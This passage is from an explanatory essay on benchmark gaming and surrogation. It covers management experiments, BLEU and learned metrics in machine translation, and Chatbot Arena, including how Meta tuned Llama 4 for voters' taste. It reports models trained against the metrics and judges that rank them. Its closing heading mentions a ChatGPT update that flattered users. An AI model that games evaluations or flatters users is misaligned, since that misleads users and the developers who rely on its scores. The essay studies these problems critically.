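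Choi and colleagues explain this by attribute substitution, an idea from psychology. When people face a hard question, they often answer an easier one without noticing. For example, a manager trying to judge whether customers will be happier might instead work out whether the survey score will go up, which may take only a minute with a spreadsheet.

In two experiments, people surrogated (treated a measure as if it were the goal itself) most when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal, and less when it depended on several. They kept favouring the measure when the researchers removed the bonus, and even when favouring it cost them money, so greed alone doesn't explain the result.

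A follow-up by the same researchers, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), found that people surrogated less if they had chosen the strategy themselves. To the researchers' surprise, taking part in the deliberation without making the choice didn't help. A manager who chose the strategy presumably remembers why the company wanted the measure.

People may surrogate, or treat a measure as the goal it stands for, even when their pay doesn't depend on it. *Surrogation*, a later study, found that the mere presence of a measure was enough to make managers do this. If that holds outside the laboratory, a team that sees its benchmark score every week is at risk even if the score doesn't affect its pay.

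### The water plant and the limits of bonus experiments

In these experiments, it is hard to tell a mistaken manager from a selfish one. *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) shows why. Eighty people recruited online played the manager of a city's water treatment plant. They chose among nine cheaper ways to treat the water, all of which met the safety limits but could lower water quality. Half received a fixed payment, and the other half received 20% of the savings.

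On the nine-step scale, people on fixed pay chose option 4.6 on average, and those on the bonus chose 7.0. The difference is large, about one standard deviation, and very unlikely to be due to chance. Akinyele counts the higher choices as surrogation. But the bonus paid people for saving money, so someone who understood that cheap water isn't the same as good water would still have earned more by choosing a high number. The result is evidence that bonuses change decisions, which few people doubted, but not that they change what people think the goal is.

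Akinyele also varied the city council's attitude. Some participants read that the council was rigid and wanted the largest savings whatever the consultant warned, while others read that it was flexible and considered such warnings. This made little difference, about half a step on the scale. But with 80 people, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from half a step in the other direction to 1.6 steps, so the experiment is weak evidence that culture doesn't matter.

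*Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation Through Narrative Reporting* (Bentley, 2019) comes closer to separating choices from beliefs. Earlier research had found that people paid on an imperfect measure distort their decisions and also come to think the measure reflects reality better than it does (surrogation). Bentley let some participants explain their decisions in words that nobody could verify, and those participants showed less of both effects.

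Bentley's explanation is that people first favour the measure for the money, which makes them uncomfortable because they know it is flawed. They then ease the discomfort by coming to believe in the measure. This fits the finding that written explanations had a larger effect on people who care more about being consistent.

Strategic Finance's *Let Me Explain!* gives the example of technicians who focus on closing many support tickets per shift instead of solving problems quickly and reliably. By Bentley's account, a technician might start by closing easy tickets to meet a quota and end up thinking that a good technician is one who closes many tickets. Similarly, a model-building team could adopt a benchmark as an admitted compromise, use it to make choices for a year, and gradually forget its initial reservations.

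Other remedies have worked only under certain conditions. Wang, Cheng and Chang (2023), in *Reducing Strategy Surrogation*, tested whether more flexible measurement systems reduce surrogation among managers choosing investments in new products. Flexibility helped when the business environment was changing quickly and when choosing one investment meant giving up another.

In a field study of 27 managers, Reinking, Arnold and Sutton found that senior executives designed dashboards so that the people below them would surrogate, meaning they would treat the measures as the strategy. The managers believed that this improved performance. That's reasonable if the measures are good and somebody more senior still checks them against the goal. A small AI team may have nobody to do that checking, because the people who chose the benchmark also follow it.

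### When everyone learns the measure

A measure can lose its value even if nobody in the organisation is confused about the goal. In *The Performance Paradox* (1994), the management scholars Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta argued that scores on a performance measure tend to converge as organisations use it. Once every hospital or sales office scores about the same, the measure no longer separates good performance from bad. Organisations then tend to look for new measures, which often rank performance differently from the old ones.

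They described four ways in which the variance disappears, and each has a counterpart in AI benchmarking.

| Mechanism | In an organisation | With AI benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Positive learning | Weak units really improve | Most models can now do the tasks |
| Perverse learning | Units learn to raise the number without improving | Developers train for the question type |
| Selection | Weak units close or lose their managers | Weak models drop out of the comparison |
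| Suppression | Units withhold results that show persistent differences | Developers leave out unflattering scores |

Suppose a company scores its branches with a random error whose standard deviation is 2 points. If the branches' true results have a standard deviation of 6 points, real differences account for 36/(36 + 4), or 90%, of the variance in the scores. If the branches become more alike and the true standard deviation falls to 2 points, that share drops to 4/(4 + 4), or 50%. A manager who keeps rewarding the top branch is then rewarding luck much more than before, even though the measure and its error haven't changed.

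The paradox is a claim about organisations, and it concerns how well a measure tells performers apart more than it concerns judgement. The right response depends on which mechanism flattened the scores. If it was positive learning, the measure has served its purpose and the organisation needs a harder one. If it was perverse learning, the flat scores hide problems that the organisation still has to find. The organisation can't tell from the scores alone which has happened.

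### Graders who change their criteria

In the examples so far, people adapted to a fixed measure, but when people judge AI outputs themselves, the standard can also change. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports this happening with a tool that helps developers build automatic checks for a language model's answers. The tool suggests criteria, the developer marks some answers as good or bad, and the tool then selects the checks that agree best with those marks.

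Nine practitioners needed criteria to grade answers, but grading also changed their criteria. Some added requirements after seeing a kind of failure they hadn't imagined, and others reinterpreted a requirement they already had. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. They argue that people can't fully settle some criteria in advance, because those criteria depend on the particular outputs people see.

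Criteria drift differs from narrowing and may be healthy. A grader who starts with "the answer should be complete" and later adds "but not padded" has learned something. The study had no outside standard for judging whether the later criteria were better. It also had only nine people using a tool for a short time, so it can't show the effects of a year of grading.

It does suggest one way narrowing could begin. If a team's criteria depend on the outputs its members see, and they see only versions that won on the benchmark, they will refine their taste within that range. Graders who see only long answers with headings may become very good at telling a well-organised one from a clumsy one without asking whether the user wanted two sentences. They wouldn't experience this as a decline, because they would be getting better at the distinctions they practise.

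A team could look for such a change by keeping a few hundred graded answers from the start of a project and mixing them, unlabelled, into later grading sessions. If the same people now prefer different answers, their criteria have changed. The team would need grades from people outside the project to learn whether the new criteria are closer to those of users or further from them.

### From schools and managers to AI teams

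The surrogation experiments concern individuals, most of whom played a role in an invented company. The school studies measured what pupils could do after whole schools had adapted to a test, and Meyer and Gupta wrote about organisations. Shankar and colleagues studied people who build AI products, but one at a time. None of this research followed a team that trained models against one benchmark for months, so applying it to such a team requires some inference.

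Koretz's result carries over best to AI benchmarks, because it doesn't depend on what anyone was thinking. Schools optimised for one test, and the gains mostly didn't appear on another test of the same subject, much as Ai2 found with Tülu 3's persona data. A developer can also check for this in a model far more easily than a district can in its pupils. Boredom and practice between tests don't affect a model's scores, and a team can run an old version and a new one on the same day.

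The findings on surrogation are harder to apply to AI developers. A participant in a laboratory has no stake in the invented company and no memory of why it adopted its measure. AI developers use their own models, read complaints and argue with colleagues, which should remind them that the score is not the goal. But they also see the score far more often and for much longer than a participant does, and they have to judge something vaguer than water quality. It isn't obvious which set of influences is stronger.

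The remedies also need some adapting for AI teams. Paying people on several measures helped in the experiments, but a team that averages ten benchmarks into one figure and selects models by that figure is again using a single measure. Letting people choose the strategy also helped, which is mildly reassuring for a team that wrote its own benchmark after long arguments about what users need. But people who join a year later had no part in that choice, and they may treat the benchmark as the definition of a good model.

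Bentley's remedy takes the least effort to try. Before each release, the people who picked the new version could write a paragraph on why users will prefer it, without mentioning the score. Even if writing the paragraph didn't change the decision, the team would have a written prediction to compare with what users later do.

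## Machine translation: a field that judged its systems by one score

A team with a narrow idea of quality can still learn from outsiders who judge its work differently, but machine translation teams had hardly any such outsiders. IBM researchers introduced an automatic score called BLEU in 2002, and *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which 98.8% of machine translation papers used it.

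A sentence can have many correct translations, so judging them by hand is slow and expensive. Researchers therefore adopted an automatic score. *Scalable Machine Translation in Memory Constrained Environments* (2016) explains that a score lets developers quickly see which changes help and lets research groups cheaply compare their systems. Developers also tuned their systems' settings directly to raise such scores.

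### How BLEU scores a translation

BLEU compares a machine's output with a reference, which is a human translation of the same text. The formula is

BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4).

Here p₁ is the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the shares of its two-, three- and four-word sequences that do. BP is a penalty for short output. Suppose the reference is "the minister said the talks would resume on Monday":

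| Machine output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the minister said the talks would end on Monday | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 1 | 66 |
| the minister said the talks would | 6/6 | 5/5 | 4/4 | 3/3 | 0.61 | 61 |
| the minister announced that negotiations will restart on Monday | 4/9 | 2/8 | 0/7 | 0/6 | 1 | 0 |

The output with the highest score gets the meaning wrong, and the only good translation scores zero.

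Without the penalty, the unfinished sentence would get a BLEU score of 100%, because all its words match and the four shares don't account for missing words. If the output has c words and the reference has a larger number, r, the penalty is e^(1 − r/c). Here it is e^(1 − 9/6), or 0.61.

In practice, people pool the counts over a whole test set, so one paraphrase doesn't reduce the total to zero. But a system that often paraphrases well still scores below one that stays close to the reference's wording. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) gives an example of a good translation that shares only one word with the reference.

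### Agreement that depended on bad systems

At WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, people rate competing systems. Researchers then check how well each automatic metric's scores correlate with those ratings. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, showed that the results of this check depend heavily on outliers and often make researchers too confident in a metric.

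For example, suppose people rate five good systems 80, 81, 82, 83 and 84, and their BLEU scores are 36, 34, 35, 33 and 32. The correlation is −0.9, so BLEU ranks them nearly backwards. Adding a terrible system with a human rating of 50 and a BLEU score of 12 raises the correlation to +0.97, although BLEU is no better at ranking the good systems.

The effect in real data was smaller. Kocmi and colleagues calculated that BLEU's average correlation with human ratings in the 2020 contest was 0.84 for all 184 systems and 0.74 without 16 outliers. More worryingly, they cite a finding by Mathur's team that even when two systems were 3 to 5 BLEU points apart, in a quarter of cases people either saw no significant difference or preferred the system with the lower score.

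Researchers could have switched from BLEU earlier. ChrF, a similar metric that compares sequences of characters instead of words, had matched human ratings better in every year that Kocmi and colleagues checked. Researchers probably stayed with BLEU partly out of habit and partly for convenience. Almost 40% of the papers from 2020 copied other systems' scores from earlier papers, which is only possible if everyone keeps using the same metric.

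### Which models Microsoft shipped

Kocmi and colleagues worked at Microsoft, which had collected 2.3 million human ratings of single sentences from 4,380 translation systems. Bilingual annotators scored each translation from 0 to 100 without seeing a reference. For 3,344 pairs of systems, the researchers checked how often a metric favoured the same system as the annotators:

| Metric | All 3,344 pairs | 1,717 pairs with a clear human preference | 78 of these, on parliamentary debates |
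|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 83.4% | 96.5% | 93.6% |
| ChrF | 75.6% | 89.5% | 57.7% |
| BLEU | 74.6% | 88.2% | 61.5% |

COMET is a learned metric, a neural network trained to predict human ratings. On the 1,717 clear pairs, BLEU scored the wrong system higher 203 times and COMET did so about 60 times. In BLEU's mistakes, the median gap between the two systems' scores was 1.3 points, although researchers had commonly treated gaps of more than one or two points as reliable.

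To find out whether BLEU had affected what Microsoft released, the researchers looked at 333 evaluations that each compared Microsoft's best model from the previous year, its newest model and another company's system. Microsoft's developers had used BLEU to guide their work on the new models and sent a model to human annotators only if its BLEU score had improved. They had no such influence over the other company's systems.

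| Pairs with a clear human preference | BLEU agrees with people | COMET agrees with people |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's new model and its old one (161 pairs) | 99.4% | 98.1% |
| Microsoft's new model and another company's (246 pairs) | 90.7% | 98.4% |

BLEU did much better on Microsoft's own models, presumably because developers had already discarded any that lowered the score. Kocmi and colleagues conclude that relying on BLEU alone held back better models and led to bad deployment decisions, although they call the evidence indirect. They would have to test the discarded models to be sure.

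The 99.4% figure can't show how many good models Microsoft discarded. If a model had to raise BLEU before anyone rated it, the new model had the higher BLEU score in every pair, and the figure means only that human raters agreed with BLEU in 160 of 161 cases. BLEU's 9% error rate on other companies' systems is a better hint that some of the discarded models were improvements.

Microsoft still paid people to check each model before release, so this isn't clearly a case of surrogation, or treating a measure as the goal. But those people saw only the models that had scored well enough on BLEU.

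### Optimising for the metrics that replaced BLEU

Kocmi and colleagues considered asking each research group to commit to a different learned metric, so that some groups might find improvements that others missed. They feared that groups would pick whichever metric made their results look best, so they recommended COMET to everyone.

Developers soon began using learned metrics to select translations and train models. A system can generate many translations of a sentence and keep the one that a metric scores highest, or the one that the metric rates most similar to the other candidates, which is called minimum Bayes risk decoding. Developers can also train a model with the metric's score as the reward. All three methods raise the metric's score partly by improving translations and partly by exploiting the metric's errors, just as picking the highest-scoring of 150 model versions favours those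 that scored well by luck.

By 2025, 11 teams at WMT reported using minimum Bayes risk decoding. In August, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking might favour systems that used such methods to choose outputs. The ranking combined three learned metrics with scores from two language-model judges.

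The human ratings came in November, in Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues' *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025). The automatic ranking had put Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters, first in 15 of 16 language pairs. Human annotators placed it lower in most of them:

| Language pair | Automatic place | Place with people | Human score | Best AI system's human score |
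|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | 1 | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| English to Russian | 1 | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Czech to German | 1 | 4–7 | 87.2 | 90.7 |
| English to Icelandic | 1 | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| English to Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

(The human places include the reference translation as a competitor, and a range means that the differences could be luck.)

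The organisers suspect that the model's training explains the difference. The training rewards included a larger version of one of the learned metrics and a language-model judge that used the same method as the two judges in the ranking. *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation* (Zheng, 2025) describes the aim as better alignment with human preferences and evaluation metrics.

The Icelandic results also show that Mathur's warning applies to the newer metrics. Across the 18 AI systems that people rated, the automatic and human rankings have a rank correlation of about 0.95. But among the four systems with the best automatic scores, people ranked the top scorer last.

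Still, people rated Shy-hunyuan-MT the best of the small, open models in 10 language pairs, so training on metrics had probably improved its translations as well as its scores. Its collapse in Egyptian Arabic may also have a separate cause. Systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead, and metrics that don't take the target language as an input would probably not penalize this.

Human ratings have problems as well. The Japanese annotators' scores for the same translations had a correlation of only 0.28, which makes the exact places less certain. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) found that learned metrics can be more accurate than untrained crowd workers. (WMT's Japanese annotators were professionals.)

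A closer comparison is between two versions of Cohere's Command A, the ordinary model and a contest version with extra training and minimum Bayes risk decoding. People rated both in seven language pairs, not counting Maasai, where nearly all the output was unusable. The contest version had the better automatic score in all seven. People rated it higher in five, including by 6 points in English to Czech. They rated it about a point lower in Czech to German, and in Egyptian Arabic they gave it 34.6, compared with 74.0 for the ordinary model. Optimising for the metrics usually improved the human ratings, but the automatic scores did not reveal the large drop in Egyptian Arabic.

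### Fluent Russian instead of Kazakh

A 2026 experiment shows how choosing translations by metric can go wrong even if nobody has trained a model on the metric. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) needed reference translations for that year's WMT in languages that had no human ones. They had seven models translate 3,277 documents, and first tried keeping the translation with the best combined rank on two learned metrics, MetricX and CometKiwi.

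A language-identification program flagged 154 of the chosen translations as in the wrong language, and nine of those flags were mistaken. Of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. The metrics had scored fluent text in a neighbouring language above correct translations. Subtracting a penalty for the wrong language from each candidate's score solved this.

Choosing among good translations was harder. Over all the candidates, the metrics agreed closely with one another, mostly because they could all detect broken output. Kanojia and colleagues then compared the metrics with human ratings from 2025, using only the translations people had rated best. MetricX had a correlation of 0.50 with the ratings, xCOMET 0.17 and CometKiwi 0.07. Correlations naturally shrink when all the translations are good, but a selector has to choose between such translations.

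WMT's annotators later rated the repaired selector's choices as highly as the strongest systems' translations when it had kept a frontier model's translation, and up to 17 points lower when it hadn't.

Some developers are now replacing learned metrics with language models as judges. In *North Small Translate* (2026), Cohere uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to evaluate its translation model because xCOMET and MetricX no longer agree well with human judgements. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) supports using language models to rank whole systems, but reports that reference-based metrics were still better at judging single passages.

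Developers have also begun to use these judges to choose outputs. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that compares candidate translations in pairs and keeps the one with the most votes. This method matched human judgement much better than the usual metric-based methods. But if evaluators rank systems with similar judges, the rankings may favour systems like this one, as happened with the learned metrics.

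WMT's organisers responded by relying less on automatic scores. In 2025, they had used the automatic ranking to choose which systems people would rate, usually about 18 per language pair. A good system that the metrics undervalued might never have reached a human annotator, much like Microsoft's discarded models. For 2026, WMT planned to have people rate every system except obvious failures.

### One yardstick and fewer kinds of research

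In 2024, the sociologists Koch and Peterson argued that benchmarking had made AI research as a whole more uniform. According to the summary of their case in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), several approaches, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly after deep learning took off around 2014. Koch and Peterson partly blame benchmarks that reward accuracy above all, because deep learning can reliably raise accuracy with more data and computing power. If researchers need a record score to publish in top venues, improving a proven method is safer than trying a new one.

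A simpler explanation is that deep learning was better at the tasks people cared about. Benchmarks could have sped up a change that would have happened anyway, and we can't tell from the timing alone which explanation is right.

The evidence that researchers came to share the same test data is firmer. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied 26,691 papers across 133 machine-learning tasks. For each task, they calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if researchers use all datasets equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The median in 2020 was 0.60. A task with five datasets would have that value if researchers used them 11, 5, 2, 1 and 1 times.

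Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. Researchers also often used data made for other tasks, and only 7.5% of papers on image generation tested their models on data created for that purpose. In language research, concentration grew more slowly, and in some versions of the analysis it may not have grown at all.

This concentration may be partly because large datasets are expensive to build and some require medical records or other data that few institutions have.

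Koch and colleagues also describe the advantages of a shared benchmark. Government funders brought benchmarks into machine learning after AI funding collapsed in the 1980s, to find out what their grants were achieving. Once researchers accepted a shared measure, they could agree on whether a method was an improvement without waiting for peer review or a theory of why it worked. Small groups could compete without paying for their own test data. Koch and colleagues say these advantages helped machine learning become a "rapid discovery science", a field that settles questions quickly and moves on.

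Machine translation did improve greatly under this system. In 2025, human raters judged Gemini 2.5 Pro's translations to be as good as or better than the professional reference translations in 10 language pairs. Nobody can say how much of that progress came from BLEU, and much of general language models' skill at translation comes from work in other areas. But without some quick automatic score, developers could hardly have tested so many ideas.

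WMT collected new texts every year, so its systems couldn't simply overfit to old test sentences, a common weakness of shared benchmarks. But new texts didn't protect it from a flawed scoring rule. Shy-hunyuan-MT won the automatic ranking on texts that were new to everyone, and WMT found the problem only because it also asked people to read the translations.

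## Chatbot Arena and Llama 4: tuning for the voters

Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks chatbots, has had both of WMT's safeguards, new texts and human judges, since it started in 2023. Its users write the questions and judge the answers, so developers can't memorise a fixed set of items. Yet in April 2025 Meta took second place with a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, while the version it released came 32nd.

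The site began as a research project at UC Berkeley. Its operators have called themselves LMSYS, then LMArena and now Arena.

### From votes to ratings

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes how voting works on Chatbot Arena. A visitor writes a prompt and sees two answers side by side, from unnamed models that the site chooses. The visitor can continue the conversation for as long as they like before voting that one answer is better, that the two tie, or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names after the vote.

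A model's share of wins depends on which opponents it meets. To allow for this, the site uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for estimating strength from paired contests. Each model i has a strength πᵢ and beats model j with probability

P = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

The leaderboard converts strengths to a scale like that of chess ratings, on which

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)).

A model rated 1300 should therefore beat one rated 1200 in 64% of decisive votes. With a gap of 15 points, the higher-rated model should win 52%.

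### Length, lists and bold type

In 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked among much larger models on Chatbot Arena. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* pointed to the model's distinctive use of lists and line breaks, and to rival Claude models refusing too many requests.

To measure the effect of style, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features to the rating formula: the answer's length and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For answers of length L₁ and L₂, the length feature is

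z = (L₁ − L₂) / (L₁ + L₂),

rescaled so that it can be compared with the other three. Dividing by the total means that 20 extra words count for a lot in a very short answer and for little in a long one. The formula then becomes

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₁ − β₂ + γ · z + (similar terms for formatting),

where β is a model's strength after allowing for style and γ is the effect of length. Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for each kind of formatting. If the features are in standard deviations, as seems likely, an answer one standard deviation longer than its equally good rival wins 56% of the time. That's worth about 43 rating points.

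The ranks before and after this correction, called style control, were:

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Style control can overcorrect. A worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better, and as LMSYS acknowledged, the method can't separate the effect of length from that of quality. It also misses any style feature that nobody has measured. In a later analysis, Arena added emoji and tone, and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative.

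### Twenty-seven private versions

Developers can test unreleased models on the site under code names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports 27 such models from Meta and 10 from Google in a sample of votes collected from January to March 2025. These counts are approximate because the researchers identified the makers by asking the models. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

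A developer could gain points through luck by testing many versions and publishing only the best score. Singh and colleagues simulated this, but they report a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Both figures can't be right for the same spread of scores. Arena replied that the researchers' simulation had nothing to do with the site's data, because they had chosen the spread themselves. In Arena's own simulation, the gain from luck was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

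A rough calculation supports Arena's figure. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points if the opponents are evenly matched and there are no tie votes. The highest-rated of 50 equally strong models would then be about 14 points above the group's average by chance.

Singh and colleagues also tried it on the live site. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the margins of error overlapped, and a 17-point gap is about what chance would produce. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version.

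The two sides also disagree about whether such a preference is a problem. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a note from the site's operators, argues that helping a developer find its best model is part of what a benchmark is for. That's reasonable if the version voters like best is also the best one to use.

The critics also complained about unequal access. They found no private models from academic labs and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. Arena answered that it had published the policy in March 2024, that any developer could test models privately if there was capacity, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025.

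### Practising on the voters' questions

Developers whose models appear more often also see more of the users' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models together. Arena said that they had understated the share of open models, which it put at 40.9%. But Singh and colleagues had counted models with fully open code and data separately, at 8.9%. Including these brings their total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users.

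Some Chatbot Arena prompts repeat from month to month. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, or about 9% counting close matches. The topics also reflect who visits the site. In one released set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

To see how much this data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, changing only the share of training examples that came from the site. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge.

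| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The researchers took the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gain was specific to the Arena. But MMLU tests knowledge, and a model could become much more helpful in conversation without knowing more facts. An independent test of conversation would have been a better check. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes, so the result doesn't show that a model's rating on the site would rise as much. Still, the experiment shows that training on the task raises scores for this kind of prompt and judge.

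### Which rules changed

Arena promised to state clearly that every developer may test several versions, to mark retired models, and to label some scores as provisional. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2025 the site strengthened its filter against repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes. Since September 2025, a model tested anonymously before its release has carried a "preliminary" label until enough new votes come in.

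An advantage gained by luck shrinks gradually as new votes come in. If the old votes still count, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would reduce an 11-point advantage to about 7 points.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy dated 30 April, adopts only some of what the critics had asked for:

| Request by Singh and colleagues | Policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
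| Publish the score of every version tested | Developers get results privately and may withdraw a model |
| Limit the number of private versions, for example to three | Several allowed, with no stated limit |
| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such quota |
| Show models according to how uncertain their ratings are | Usually equal chances, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Public list |

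Retiring models can affect the rankings because the Bradley-Terry model gives each model a single strength, whatever the task. Singh and colleagues found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, though it listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, the share of prompts in Russian had grown from 1% to 15.7%. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking.

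### The Llama 4 that voters saw

Meta's launch announcement, which Willison reproduces, gave a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. Meta therefore disclosed that this was a special version, but readers could easily miss what that meant. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), that version ranked second, or fifth with style control.

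After users noticed that the downloadable Maverick behaved differently, the site's operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The experimental version's answers were consistently longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoji. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then added the released version to the leaderboard, where The Decoder found it in 32nd place on 12 April.

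The released model wasn't necessarily as weak as that rank suggests. The Decoder noted that many of the models were only slightly apart, and that even the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of 101 models at its release on an index combining many benchmarks.

Correcting for length and formatting moved the experimental version down by only three places, so they explain only part of the difference between the two versions. Arena found that it fell in rank when the correction also covered emoji and tone. The remaining difference could come from charm that none of these features measure, or from better answers.

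Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed the uneven quality on services that were still setting up the models. Setup problems may explain some users' complaints, but not why Meta submitted a different version to the Arena.

### What LeCun said, and the reorganisation

Around the start of 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". The public record supports this for the Arena. LeCun may have meant that Meta did it for other benchmarks too, but the Arena's records can't confirm that.

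The claim that the episode damaged trust inside Meta rests on LeCun's word. He said chief executive Mark Zuckerberg was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". LeCun isn't a neutral source, because he was leaving to found a startup. Ngo (2026) also reports, in *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’*, that he was publicly critical of Meta's new AI leadership.

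Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* summarises how Meta reorganised. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, the company behind SWE-bench Pro, for roughly $14–15 billion and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun links the reorganisation to the benchmark controversy. But Llama 4 had also disappointed many users, and Meta might have made the same changes even if it had never entered the experimental version.

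### The leaderboard in late 2026

The leaderboard kept growing after the controversy. Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put Arena's annualised revenue at $100 million in June, from evaluations it sells to AI labs and other companies. Arena therefore earns money from developers whose models it ranks, which is a conflict of interest but not evidence that payments affect the rankings.

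The top models now have very close ratings. In early September, the first three were rated 1507, 1505 and 1504, and the top ten were within about 15 points, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese summary of the rankings. The leader would beat the tenth model in about 52% of decisive votes. An 11-point gain from luck, which looked small in 2025, would have lifted the model in 20th place into the top ten.

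Ratings bunch together like this even though, unlike exam scores, they have no maximum. Many everyday questions are easy for all the leading models, and votes on them may depend mostly on taste. In November 2025 the operators added a leaderboard for the most demanding 5.5% of prompts, which they say separates models more sharply.

Arena now also ranks models without waiting for new votes. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, AutoEvals, introduced in July 2026, judges answers using models trained on millions of past votes. Like the learned metrics in machine translation, these models can reproduce the preferences in their training data on any number of new questions.

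### Luck and taste

Almost every vote on Chatbot Arena works as a fresh test. The luck in a version's score is adaptive overfitting in the strict sense, and Arena is right that it shrinks quickly as new votes come in. Repeated prompts are closer to contamination, and new votes help with that only if their prompts are new too.

New votes don't remove an advantage that comes from pleasing the voters. If people who spend a minute comparing two answers tend to prefer the longer, more cheerful one, they will probably do so again next month with different questions. Chen and colleagues found that such preferences can be stable even when voters' standards rise. On pairs of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024, and it also rose among votes from the same internet addresses. But the stronger model's share of decisive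 votes showed no trend in 2024.

The experimental Maverick's success looks mostly like this second kind of advantage. The published contests show a consistent style that voters liked, and another thousand votes from similar visitors would probably have confirmed its high rank. Meta would have needed a different test to learn whether that style also helped people with long documents or daily work.

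A fixed idea of a good answer was built into Chatbot Arena's voting, but it's less clear that Meta's developers had come to share it. They tuned one version of Llama 4 for the voters and released a different one. If they had believed the chattier version was the better model, they would presumably have released it.

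## Two release decisions the tests could not settle

Meta put the voter-pleasing version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard but released a different one. In the same month, April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update with a related fault, although some of its testers had felt that something was off. Ten months later, Anthropic's tests could no longer show that Claude Opus 4.6 lacked a dangerous ability, so the company relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees instead and released the model.

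### An update that flattered its users

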